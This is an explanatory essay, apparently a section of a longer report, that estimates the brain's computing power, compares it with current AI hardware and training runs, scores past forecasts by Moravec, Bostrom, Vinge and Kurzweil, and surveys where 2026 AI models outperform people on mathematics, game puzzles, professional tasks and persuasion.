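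In 2020 David Beniaguev and colleagues tried to measure how complicated a neuron is. They took a detailed computer simulation of one large cortical neuron, fed it random inputs, and trained artificial networks to predict its output to the millisecond. Small networks failed, and the one that succeeded had seven layers of 128 channels each. One type of receptor, the NMDA receptor, seemed to cause most of the difficulty, because a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough when the researchers removed the receptor's effects.

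By Carlsmith's calculation, the seven-layer network needs about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. Using one for each neuron would raise the cost of a brain far above the other estimates:

| Model of a neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 100 billion neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Simple artificial unit, updated 100 times a second | 100 | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich model | 13,000 | 10^15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model | 1.2 million | 10^17 |
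| Seven-layer network | 20 billion | 2 × 10^21 |

The last row is the best evidence for a very high figure, but there are several reasons to doubt it. Beniaguev and colleagues acknowledge that a much smaller network might do the same job. They also imitated a simulation rather than a living neuron, and matched its voltage and spike times perhaps more exactly than a brain needs.

A system can also be hard to predict without being good at computing. Meteorologists need a supercomputer to predict a hurricane, but nobody could use a hurricane as a supercomputer. Beniaguev and colleagues propose a fairer test, in which researchers would try to teach a single biological neuron a task that their network could learn, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence that neurons are powerful computers. The computer scientist Paul Christiano, who advised Carlsmith, was very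 sceptical that a neuron could do it.

Dario Amodei, another of Carlsmith's advisers and later the head of Anthropic, suggested why dendrites might add little computation. Dendrites form a tree, and the number of places where branches can combine signals can't exceed the number of inputs. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs, each addition takes 1 FLOP, and each more complicated operation takes 10. A neuron without branches needs 1,000 additions and one such operation, or 1,010 FLOP. Ten branches that each process 100 inputs before passing on the result bring the total to 1,120. Even with a separate branch for every input, the total would be only about twelve times that of the unbranched neuron.

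The argument is weaker than it looks because it compares the branches with a neuron that processes all its inputs at every step. At one spike a second per synapse, only about one of the 1,000 inputs is active in any millisecond. If each branch still needed updating every millisecond, a hundred branches could take a hundred or more times as much computation as processing only the active inputs. Carlsmith thinks dendrites are probably the largest source of uncertainty about what makes neurons fire. He still found simple models more persuasive, partly because several experts expected a handful of branches per neuron to be enough.

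### Learning, chemicals and glia

Brains also change as they learn, and nobody knows what rule these changes follow. Many of them are slow. Over two weeks, adult mice lose and regrow only 3 to 5 per cent of the tiny spines on their dendrites where synapses form. A computer simulating a brain could do a great deal of arithmetic for each of these slow changes and still do far less in total than it does for spikes.

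Changes in the strength of existing synapses can happen within milliseconds, so they matter more. The simplest models take 3 to 5 FLOP per update, and the method developers use to train artificial networks adds roughly as much computing as running them takes. On either model, learning fits within the allowance of 100 FLOP per spike. However, the neuroscientist Konrad Kording suggested to Carlsmith that the brain may also adjust its ion channels, the pores that let charged atoms through a neuron's membrane. Neurons have far more ion channels than synapses, so learning could take much more computing.

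Neurons also release chemicals that spread through the surrounding tissue and alter how whole groups of cells behave. These chemicals clearly affect thought, for example during a sudden fright, but simulating them may not take much computing. It may take hundreds of spikes to release a single packet of neuropeptides, one class of these chemicals, and the packet then drifts slowly to many cells at once. A program could represent that with a few slowly changing numbers for a whole region.

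Glia, the brain's other main type of cell, may do some computing as well. In zebrafish, star-shaped glia called astrocytes accumulate evidence that the fish's efforts are failing and eventually make it change its behaviour. Better counts put the ratio of glia to neurons at about one to one, rather than the ten to one once given in textbooks. If a glial cell took as much computing to model as a neuron, including glia would only double the total. Glia probably take less, since one estimate is that the average non-neuronal cell uses just 3 per cent as much energy as a neuron.

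Any of these judgments could be wrong, and one process that takes a lot of computation would be enough to raise the total. Carlsmith relies heavily on the view, held by most of the experts he consulted, that spikes are the brain's main way of handling information. But spikes are easier to measure than the chemistry inside a synapse, so neuroscientists may have overlooked something their instruments can't detect.

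### Why the count might be too high

Counting a machine's parts can also greatly overstate its computing power. Nvidia's V100, a chip from 2017, has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and runs at about 10^9 clock cycles per second. Someone who didn't understand the chip might count one FLOP per transistor per cycle and estimate 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The chip actually delivers about 10^14 FLOP/s, so the estimate would be about 200,000 times too high. Each useful operation takes many transistors working together, and a brain may likewise need many spikes for one useful step.

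There is some evidence that the brain uses neurons redundantly. When researchers record from a local network of thousands of neurons, they often find that about ten variables describe most of its activity. Many of the neurons may carry the same information because a single neuron is too unreliable to carry it alone. A computer has reliable parts, so it could store that information once.

The same problem affects estimates that count things smaller than spikes. The philosopher Paul Thagard estimated 10^21 calculations a second by counting proteins as processors, and another author got the same figure from microtubules, the tiny tubes that stiffen cells. Counting smaller parts gives a larger total because there are more of them and they change faster. Such a total is informative only if there is evidence that the parts do separate useful work.

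Carlsmith finds the arguments for a figure below his range of 10^13 to 10^17 more convincing than the arguments for one above it, so he thinks 10^15, in the middle of the range, is probably enough.

### The limit set by energy

Physics gives an upper bound that doesn't depend on knowing which parts of a neuron matter. Landauer's limit on the energy needed to erase a bit is *kT* ln 2, where *T* is the temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. Carlsmith calls the approach based on it the limit method. The bound follows in three steps:

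1. Body temperature is about 310 kelvin, so erasing a bit takes at least 1.38 × 10^-23 × 310 × 0.693, or about 3 × 10^-21 joules.
2. The brain uses about 20 watts, which is 20 joules a second.
3. Dividing 20 by 3 × 10^-21 gives about 7 × 10^21. The brain can't erase more bits than that in a second.

Anders Sandberg published a figure of 1.6 × 10^22 in 2016, using a lower value for the energy per bit. The difference matters little given the other uncertainties.

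The bound applies to erased bits, so converting it to FLOP/s requires assuming that a computer needs at most one FLOP for each bit the brain erases. This is probably generous, because a single FLOP handles many bits. The brain probably does erase bits, since a neuron receives thousands of signals and sends out either a spike or nothing, which discards most of what it received. Physics does allow a computer to avoid erasing anything, through reversible computing, in which every step keeps enough information to run backwards.

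Real neurons also seem to use far more energy than the minimum that physics requires for the information they handle. Simon Laughlin and colleagues estimated in 1998 that cells and synapses use 10^5 to 10^8 times that minimum. Dividing the bound of 7 × 10^21 bits a second by those factors gives roughly 10^14 to 10^17, close to the range Carlsmith got by counting spikes. The comparison is crude, since a bit is not a FLOP, but it makes a figure near the bound look unlikely.

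Landauer's limit also counts against the highest estimate in the table. If neurons carried out the 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s of the seven-layer networks, erasing even one bit per FLOP would put the brain within a factor of four of the limit. The networks probably need more computation to predict a neuron's output than the neuron uses to produce it.

The energy bound doesn't limit how much computing it would take to simulate the brain's physics. Following every molecule in a brain would take about 10^43 FLOP/s by one estimate, and copying a particular person's brain may require more detail than matching what people can do. Carlsmith does not consider the limit method conclusive, but he thinks it unlikely that matching what people can do requires more computing than the bound, partly because his other methods give lower figures.

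### Communication, memory and bandwidth

Carlsmith's communication method estimates the brain's computing from how fast it moves information. AI Impacts estimated how many connections signals cross per second in a brain, and compared this with a standard test of how fast supercomputers follow the links in a large network. The ratio between scores on that test and FLOP/s was fairly constant across a few supercomputers. Applying the same ratio to the brain gives about 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. But designers chose that ratio for their own purposes, and evolution may have produced a different one in the brain. Carlsmith did not check the estimate and gives it little weight.

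The brain's memory and communication may be harder for a computer to match than its arithmetic. Carlsmith's figures all assume that the computer has enough memory and can move data quickly enough to keep its processors busy. When Izhikevich simulated a network the size of a human brain, storing the strengths of all its synapses would have taken 10,000 terabytes. He didn't have that much memory, so his program had to regenerate the network's connections at every time step.

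Moravec's assumption of one byte per synapse gives a lower figure of 100 terabytes. Even that would fill the built-in memory of 1,250 H100 chips, at 80 gigabytes each. A synapse also stores its strength where it uses it, whereas an ordinary computer has to fetch the number from memory first. If the computer has to fetch one byte for each spike that reaches a synapse, 10^15 arrivals a second would require moving 1,000 terabytes a second. An H100 can read about 3 terabytes a second from its memory, so this alone would take more than 300 of them.

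The demands for memory and data movement could shrink for the same reasons as the demand for arithmetic. A program that stored each message once, instead of spreading it over thousands of unreliable neurons, would need less memory and move less data. But a computer with a theoretical peak of 10^15 FLOP/s may still be unable to do a brain's work at a brain's speed, even with the right software.

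## Has computing reached the brain's level, and was that enough?

In 2008 IBM's Roadrunner became the first computer to sustain 10^15 FLOP/s, Carlsmith's middle estimate for a human brain. It filled a large room at Los Alamos, where scientists used it to model ageing nuclear weapons, but it could not hold a conversation. A single chip now does as many operations a second, although with less precise numbers.

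### Moore's law and the end of faster clocks

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he predicted that it would double every two years. People have since applied the name "Moore's law" to other trends, including processor speed. Bostrom used it that way in 1998 but warned that speed and component density might not always rise together. He suggested restating the law as growth in the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys, after inflation.

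Speed and density came apart a few years later because of heat. The power that a transistor uses is roughly proportional to

C × V² × f,

where C is its capacitance (how much charge it takes to switch it at a given voltage), V is the voltage and f is how often it switches. For about thirty years, engineers who shrank a transistor to 70 per cent of its width could also cut its voltage to 70 per cent and switch it 40 per cent faster. Each transistor then used half as much power. Twice as many fitted into the same area, so the chip ran faster without getting hotter.

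By the mid-2000s the voltage was so low that transistors leaked current even when they were off, so engineers could not cut the voltage much further. At a constant voltage, the same shrinking and speeding up doubles the heat from each square centimetre. Intel sold a 3.8 GHz processor in 2004 but cancelled a planned 4 GHz version, and an H100 runs at less than 2 GHz.

Chipmakers used the extra transistors to put more processors on each chip. An H100 has nearly 17,000 simple cores that work at the same time. This suits neural networks, which mostly multiply large grids of numbers, because a chip can calculate many entries in the result at once. Bostrom had expected brain-like programs to run well on large numbers of moderately fast processors.

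Moore's law still holds in his restated version. Epoch AI estimates that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown by about 49 per cent a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years. It barely grew until mid-2024, then grew much faster as buyers moved to a new generation of chips. Nvidia's GB300 costs 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, adjusted for inflation, but does about 200 times as much work.

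### A chip, a cluster and a brain

The table compares current hardware with a brain at 10^15 FLOP/s. The chip figures come from Nvidia, whose latest AI chip is Rubin. Colossus 2, in Memphis, is the largest AI data centre Epoch AI knows of, with the computing power of 1.475 million H100s. The world total is from The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

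| Hardware | Peak FLOP/s (16-bit) | Brains at 10^15 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| One H100 | 10^15 | 1 |
| One Rubin | 4 × 10^15 | 4 |
| 100-megawatt site with 40,000 Rubins | 1.6 × 10^20 | 160,000 |
| Colossus 2 | 1.5 × 10^21 | 1.5 million |
| All AI chips, January 2026 | 1.5 × 10^22 | 15 million |

These are theoretical peaks, and real programs often reach less than half of them. But a Rubin can do 5 × 10^16 operations a second when it runs a trained model with 4-bit numbers, and a synapse may store no more than about five bits.

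Colossus 2 also exceeds 10^21 FLOP/s, which Carlsmith thought was very probably enough to match the brain. In raw computing speed alone, one existing machine exceeds nearly all serious estimates of what is needed.

Hardware for one brain's worth of arithmetic is also cheap by laboratory standards. In 2020 a chip with about 10^14 FLOP/s cost roughly $10,000, and matching a brain took ten of them, or about $100,000. By 2025 a single H100 provided that much computing power for $26,000, according to Epoch AI. Google pays its manufacturing partners about $4,400 for the same computing power in its own TPU v6e chips. These prices exclude the rest of the server and the electricity. The Rubin site needs about 625 watts for every 10^15 FLOP/s, some thirty times what a brain uses.

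Memory has not kept up with arithmetic. A Rubin has 288 gigabytes of fast memory, according to specifications Wccftech published, so it would take about 350 of them to hold the 100 terabytes that a brain needs at one byte per synapse. The site with 40,000 Rubins has enough arithmetic for 160,000 brains but fast memory for only about 120. If a digital brain needs a separate byte for each synapse, memory is now a much tighter limit than FLOP/s.

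### Scoring the hardware forecasts

Several famous predictions of superhuman AI started from hardware trends. The best known is in the American inventor Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, which AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs step by step. Kurzweil and the other forecasters made separate claims about hardware and intelligence, and the hardware claims are much easier to check.

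| Forecaster | Hardware | Result | Intelligence | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge, 1993 | The long trend continues | Correct | Greater than human between 2005 and 2030 | Open |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 instructions a second in home computers before 2030 | Correct for speed, wrong for memory | Machines match the last human strengths within about 50 years | Open |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Supercomputers reach 10^14 by 2004–2008 and 10^17 by 2015–2024 | Correct | A case for superintelligence by about 2033 | Open |
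| Kurzweil, 2005 | $1,000 buys 10^16 calculations a second by 2020 | Wrong | Machines pass the Turing test by 2029; "singularity" around 2045 | Open |

Moravec thought humanlike machines would make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000, or roughly $2,000 in today's money. Nvidia launched the RTX 5090, a gaming graphics card, at that price in 2025. It does about 10^14 operations a second but has 32 gigabytes of memory, about a three-thousandth of what Moravec said a brain needs. He and Bostrom both assumed memory would keep pace with speed, and Bostrom expected speed to be the harder problem.

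Moravec's earlier forecasts were less successful. Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that in 1974 he put the brain at 10^12 operations a second and thought a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could build such a computer in about ten years. No such project followed. By the mid-1980s he had raised the figure to 10^13 and expected a $10,000 computer to reach it by 2020 or 2030. His 1998 forecast raised the figure tenfold again. The success of the 1998 forecast is therefore less impressive than if he had never changed his estimate, although he did have to predict three decades of falling prices.

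Vinge relied on the hardware trend without giving his own figure for the brain. He reported that most participants at a 1992 workshop thought computers would match the brain's hardware in ten to forty years, while a minority thought computers of the time might be ten billion times too weak. He expected the software to take so much trial and error that intelligent machines would arrive only after hardware was well beyond the brain's level. He also wrote that if his prediction failed, hardware performance would level off in the early 2000s. Clock speeds levelled off around then, but total computing power did not.

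Bostrom's predicted dates for hardware were good. By October 2005 IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations a second, and by 2020 Japan's Fugaku had reached about 4 × 10^17. His "wild guess" about software, that by 2012 neuroscientists would know enough about the brain's principles for engineers to implement them, was wrong. He also wrote that backpropagation, a method of training neural networks, scaled badly beyond a few thousand neurons, but developers now use it to train models with hundreds of billions of parameters. In 2008 he added that he had only outlined a case and put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50 per cent.

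Kurzweil's dates for cheap hardware were too early. The German magazine Computerwoche lists his prediction that $1,000 would buy 10^16 calculations a second by 2020. At the chip prices Carlsmith gave that year, $1,000 bought about 10^13. Gaming cards were better value but still fell far short. Kurzweil also expected $1,000 to buy 10^17 by the early 2030s. If calculations per dollar grow by 49 per cent a year, starting from the H100's 2025 price, that would take until about 2045. The same list includes his prediction that computers would simulate the entire human brain by 2025, which has not happened.

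Kurzweil's date for the singularity is harder to assess. He chose 2045 because he expected that by then the computing power produced each year would be a billion times that of all human brains. AI Impacts sees no clear reason why the singularity should require a factor of a billion. It also points out that Kurzweil argued that software would develop fast but did not compare its speed of development with that of hardware.

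All four men's predicted dates for superhuman intelligence are still in the future, so nobody can check them yet. Accurate hardware forecasts give these dates only limited support, because each date also depends on a guess about software.

### The software objection

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI and Moravec's adviser in the 1970s, believed that the computers of his day were already fast enough for human-level intelligence. He joked that the field still needed the work of two Newtons and three Einsteins. If he was right, decades of faster chips did not address the real obstacle. Even Kurzweil called hardware "necessary but not sufficient".

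Moravec replied that AI had progressed as fast as the hardware its researchers could afford. Budgets shrank as computers got cheaper, so from 1960 to 1990 a typical AI program ran at about a million instructions a second, which he compared to the brainpower of an insect. At that speed a vision program could follow a white line. With ten million instructions a second it could track complex grey patterns, and with a hundred million it could follow a road. When researchers got faster machines in the 1990s, robots began to drive long distances.

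This suggests that McCarthy was wrong about the hardware of the 1970s, but it doesn't explain where the programs come from. Moravec gave part of the answer when he noticed that the best programs on slow computers were hand-crafted, while those on faster computers increasingly relied on learning. The first programs for reading printed text used detectors that people had designed for parts of letters. Once computers were about ten times faster, programs appeared that could learn unusual typefaces, and later ones learned everything from examples.

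Developers train today's language models in a broadly similar way. They start with a network with random parameters and have it predict the next piece of a text. Backpropagation calculates how much each parameter contributed to the error, and the training program adjusts them all slightly. After trillions of predictions, the network can write grammatical English, though nobody gave it rules of grammar. Carlsmith describes training as a way of turning computation and data into "software you wouldn't otherwise know how to make".

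Human brains also seem to learn much of their software. Bostrom cites an experiment in which researchers rerouted signals from newborn ferrets' eyes to the part of the brain that normally handles sound, which then became sensitive to visual features. People blind from an early age can use their visual cortex to read Braille. If the cortex is this flexible, engineers may not have to discover a separate design for each human ability.

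Training a model takes far more computation than running it. The image classifier ResNet-152 needs about 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture, but its training took about 10^19, a billion times as much. A computer that could run a human-level program might therefore be much too slow to train one. This weakens the comparison between a computer's FLOP/s and a brain's, but it also means that the difficulty of producing the software depends partly on computing power, which researchers can measure.

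### What more training compute buys

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve as its size, its data and its training compute increase. Researchers call such regularities scaling laws. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a widely used version in 2022:

L = E + A / N^0.34 + B / D^0.28.

L is the average error in predicting the next token (a word or part of a word), N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens in the training data, and A and B are constants. E is the error that would remain no matter how large the model and its training data became, because the next word can't always be predicted from the text before it. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so the formula shows how best to divide a fixed amount of compute between a bigger model and more data.

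When compute is divided optimally between model size and training data, ten times as much compute removes about 30 per cent of the error above the minimum, E. Halving that error takes about 90 times as much compute, or about 50 times as much as implied by a 2024 reanalysis by Epoch AI researchers, who found mistakes in the original fit. On either estimate, the gains are predictable enough for a company to plan around.

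A lower prediction error isn't the same as higher intelligence, and the formula doesn't predict which abilities will appear at which level of error. The evidence linking compute to ability comes from experience. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold every year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in all. Over those years, the models improved greatly on almost every test. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, the best score has risen steadily by 14 points a year since September 2024.

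That was when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which learn by trial and error to work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this training improved by only 6 points a year, so some of the recent progress comes from new methods and from using more computing for each answer.

Better methods also reduce the compute needed for a given result. In 2024 Epoch AI researchers estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of language prediction had been halving about every eight months. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of using models to reach a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. If cheaper chips account for a factor of about 1.5, better algorithms and competition between companies account for roughly 3 to 7. McCarthy was therefore right that ideas matter, though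 the improvements have come from many modest ones.

### A lifetime of thinking and a training run

A brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s would do 10^24 FLOP in a billion seconds, or about 32 years. That is roughly all the computing behind an educated adult, including the learning. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, released in 2023, and that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4, released in 2025. By this measure, training GPT-4 took as much computing as 20 brains do in 32 years, and training Grok 4 took as much as 500 do. At 40 per cent of its peak speed, Colossus 2 would do one brain's 32 years of computing in about half an hour.

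The result depends heavily on the figure for the brain:

| Brain's FLOP/s | FLOP in 10^9 seconds | GPT-4, in lifetimes | Grok 4, in lifetimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 10^22 | 2,000 | 50,000 |
| 10^15 | 10^24 | 20 | 500 |
| 10^17 | 10^26 | 0.2 | 5 |
| 10^21 | 10^30 | 0.00002 | 0.0005 |

If the brain performs 10^17 FLOP/s or less, developers have already used more computing to train one model than a person's brain does in 32 years. So if a machine trained on this scale still can't do something an ordinary adult can, too little computing is probably not the reason. At the middle estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s, GPT-4's training used 20 times as much computing as a brain does in 32 years, yet GPT-4 clearly fell short of an educated adult in many ways. The brain may perform much more than 10^15 FLOP/s, but current training methods are also wasteful, as shown by how much data they need.

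Someone who hears and reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 330 million words in 30 years. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, which is more than 30,000 times as many. Breadth explains part of the difference, since the model learned several languages and far more facts than anyone could remember. But it doesn't explain how a child can learn a new word from a few examples.

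People also learn from their senses. Vinge estimated that the optic nerve can carry around a million bits a second, or about 80 terabytes over 30 years of waking life. Fifteen trillion tokens of text take up about 60 terabytes, so by this count the person and the model receive similar amounts of data. However, most of what the eye sends is repetitive, and people who are blind from birth learn to speak and reason well without it.

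The figure of 10^24 leaves out what a child's brain inherits from evolution. Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra estimated in 2020 that all the nervous systems in evolutionary history had performed something like 10^41 FLOP. No computer will repeat that soon. But the genome is too short to hold much knowledge, so evolution more likely passes on an efficient way of learning, and engineers could find one without repeating evolution's search. Such learning is physically possible, since a child's brain learns language from a few hundred million words.

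### Power and chip supply

Computing power can't grow exponentially forever. Bostrom noted that even a civilisation spreading through space at the speed of light would gain resources only in proportion to the cube of the time. Nearer limits are harder to judge. Moravec recalled that experienced engineers had predicted the end of chip progress in the mid-1970s, and again in 1996, for detailed and sensible reasons. Later engineers found ways around most of the problems they described, but never completely solved overheating, which is why processor clock speeds stopped rising.

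Electricity is a more immediate concern because recent growth has come largely from using more chips, and newer chips each draw more power. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra uses 1,400 watts, twice as much as an H100, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets*. The 99 data centres that Epoch AI tracks could together draw 20.4 gigawatts, nearly twice New York City's peak demand. Colossus 2's computers account for about 1.2 gigawatts. Microsoft plans a site in Wisconsin with almost 2.3 gigawatts by 2028, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*.

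Building a data center of a gigawatt or more takes about two years, so the plans for early 2028 are already visible. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continued, the largest one in January 2028 would have about 6 million H100-equivalents. The largest now planned for that date, Meta's Hyperion, would have 3.7 million. Growth in the size of single data centers may therefore soon slow, although companies can also spread a training run across several of them.

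The computing power used in the largest training runs is rising fivefold a year, while the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is rising about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. The largest run therefore takes roughly twice as large a share of the supply every year. Grok 4's training used about 1 per cent of the computation that all the world's AI chips in January 2026 could do in 100 days, running at 40 per cent of their peak speed. If that share doubled every year, a single run would need all the world's AI chips within seven years. Money would probably run out sooner, because training costs have been rising 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, if a run costs $1 billion now, its successor in five years would cost about $500 billion.

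The shortage is worse in some countries than others. Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's own chips, has only 7 per cent of Colossus 2's computing power, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. That is still about 10^20 FLOP/s, equivalent to 100,000 brains at the middle estimate.

How much a slowdown in hardware growth would matter depends on how much computing the brain does. If the brain runs at 10^15 FLOP/s, developers already have far more computing power than a brain, and better learning methods could keep improving their models even without more chips. If it runs at 10^21 FLOP/s, Colossus 2 would need more than 50 years to match the computing a brain does in one lifetime. A long stall in chips or electricity could then put human-level AI out of reach unless someone found a much more efficient design than the brain's.

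## Where do machines already outperform people, and what does that show?

By the middle estimates, developers have already used more computation to train a single model than a human brain uses in a lifetime. Researchers measure the resulting abilities by giving machines and people the same tasks and comparing the results.

For decades, each machine that beat people could do only one task. IBM's Deep Blue won at chess in 1997, and Google DeepMind's AlphaGo won at Go in 2016. In 2020, the same company's AlphaFold 2 entered a contest to predict the shapes of proteins from their chemical sequences. Its median score was 92.4 out of 100, and a score of about 90 is roughly as good as a laboratory measurement, which can take months. By contrast, the leading systems of 2026 are language models that can attempt almost any task a person can do at a computer.

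### Mathematics

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. Research mathematicians wrote the problems to have definite answers that a computer can check. When Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of it, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent, and the next best models, two from Anthropic, scored 87.8 per cent (OpenAI, *GPT-6 Astra*). These scores are for a corrected set of 43 problems, which Epoch AI published in June after finding errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems.

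Tier 4 has no human score for comparison. Each problem's author could presumably solve it, but probably no single mathematician could solve nearly all of them. OpenAI also paid for FrontierMath, and before the correction it had the solutions to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems, as Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* discloses. There is no sign that this helped the earlier model GPT-5.4 Pro, which solved 25 per cent of the problems OpenAI had seen and 55 per cent of those it had not.

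Someone already knows the answer to every FrontierMath problem. To test models on problems that nobody had solved, Epoch AI used open questions from Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who left behind hundreds of them. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues these questions, picked 68 that he considered especially difficult and interesting. The test compares the models with every mathematician who had tried these problems and failed. Each model got one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and had to write its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 and four other models solved none.

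With bigger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved 5 problems in all, at a total cost of more than $220,000. Another 172 attempts at the remaining problems all failed. Lean makes the test harder than ordinary mathematics, because a proof can't cite a known theorem until someone has translated it into Lean. When an OpenAI model settled a different Erdős problem in May, its proof took 18 pages in English and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

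By 29 October, people or machines had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs, produced by a model the company has not made public. OpenAI warned that the results without a Lean proof could contain errors, The Next Web reports, and mathematicians will need a long time to read them all. OpenAI can also choose not to publish its failures. When it announced ten earlier results in August, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown acknowledged that the model had failed on other major problems, but the company did not disclose how many (eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*).

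Lean can confirm that a proof is correct but not that the result is new. In October 2025 an OpenAI vice president claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. It had found solutions in published papers that Bloom did not know about, and Bloom called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). By contrast, he called the ten results of August 2026 "big news".

One of Astra's later results concerns prime numbers that lie close together. For more than a decade, mathematicians could prove only that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann recently lowered the figure to 240, and OpenAI then published a proof, made with Astra's help, that lowers it to 186.

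### Unfamiliar games

A sceptic may suspect that models do well at mathematics because they have read so much of it. The ARC Prize Foundation designs tests that make prior reading less useful. In its ARC-AGI-3, the player must work out the rules and goal of a simple game by trying things, without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the model with about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles. People can solve every game in the set. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it, which excludes those who gave up.

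The best model scored 0.5 per cent when the test appeared in March 2026. In September, Astra scored 62.7 per cent with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9 per cent with another, the Provider Adapter. A harness is the software that shows the game to the model and passes back its moves. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes, while the Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long records of play. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels.

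The harness made a larger difference than the amount of reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7 per cent on the Provider Adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort on the standard harness. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol had used the standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown that Sol scored about three times as high when it could keep its reasoning.

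The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, but the Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing a model with people, since people don't forget their reasoning after every move. But the games have fixed rules and a definite goal, and ARC Prize doesn't claim that a model that masters them has reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), a common name for roughly human-level AI.

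### Professional work and persuasion

Other researchers have compared machines with professionals. Qubit's *Sokkal pontosabban diagnosztizál bonyolult eseteket a Microsoft AI-rendszere, mint a háziorvosok* (2026) describes a *Science* study of MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system whose AI agents question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. In *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, Barton (2026) gave accounting tasks to 12 licensed accountants and several models on behalf of Mercor, which sells human expertise to AI developers. GeekWeek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?* reports that Ruslan Rust and colleagues asked 15 language models to find errors planted in medical papers.

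| Task | Machine | Score | People | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing 304 complex published cases | MAI-DxO | 83% | Doctors without a relevant specialism | 36% |
| Diagnosing emergency cases | MAI-DxO | 80% | Doctors without a relevant specialism | 47% |
| Simplified accounting tasks | Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 12 junior accountants | about 37% |
| Finding errors planted in medical papers | Claude Opus 5.5 | 96% | 607 scientific reviewers | 27% |

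All of these comparisons favour the machine somewhat. The reviewers in the 2008 experiment were not told to list every error, so many may have stopped at the first fatal one. The accountants were juniors, and Barton had simplified the tasks. The medical study included no specialists, who would handle the complex cases in practice. Even so, the medical result is the strongest of the three, because doctors and machine worked on the same cases and the doctors could use textbooks and online sources. Microsoft's elaborate arrangement of agents contributed little, since GPT-5, a general model from 2025, scored 78.9 per cent without it.

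Persuasion depends on social skill, which Bostrom's definition of superintelligence includes. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a preprint from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, reports that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This is evidence against the idea that machines excel only at technical work. But persuasion is unusual among social skills because its results are quick and easy to measure. A canvasser knows within minutes whether someone has donated, while a manager may wait years to learn whether a promotion was wise.

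### Time horizons

Scores on different tests don't share a scale, so METR proposed one based on human working time in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, at which it succeeds half the time. METR calculates it as follows:

1. Skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long they take.
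2. The model attempts the same tasks.
3. METR fits a curve to the results, in which the chance of success falls as the human time *t* rises:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here *h* is the horizon, and β measures how steeply the chance of success declines. When *t* equals *h*, that chance is one half. The horizon doesn't measure how long the model works. A model with a 10-hour horizon may finish a 10-hour task in minutes.

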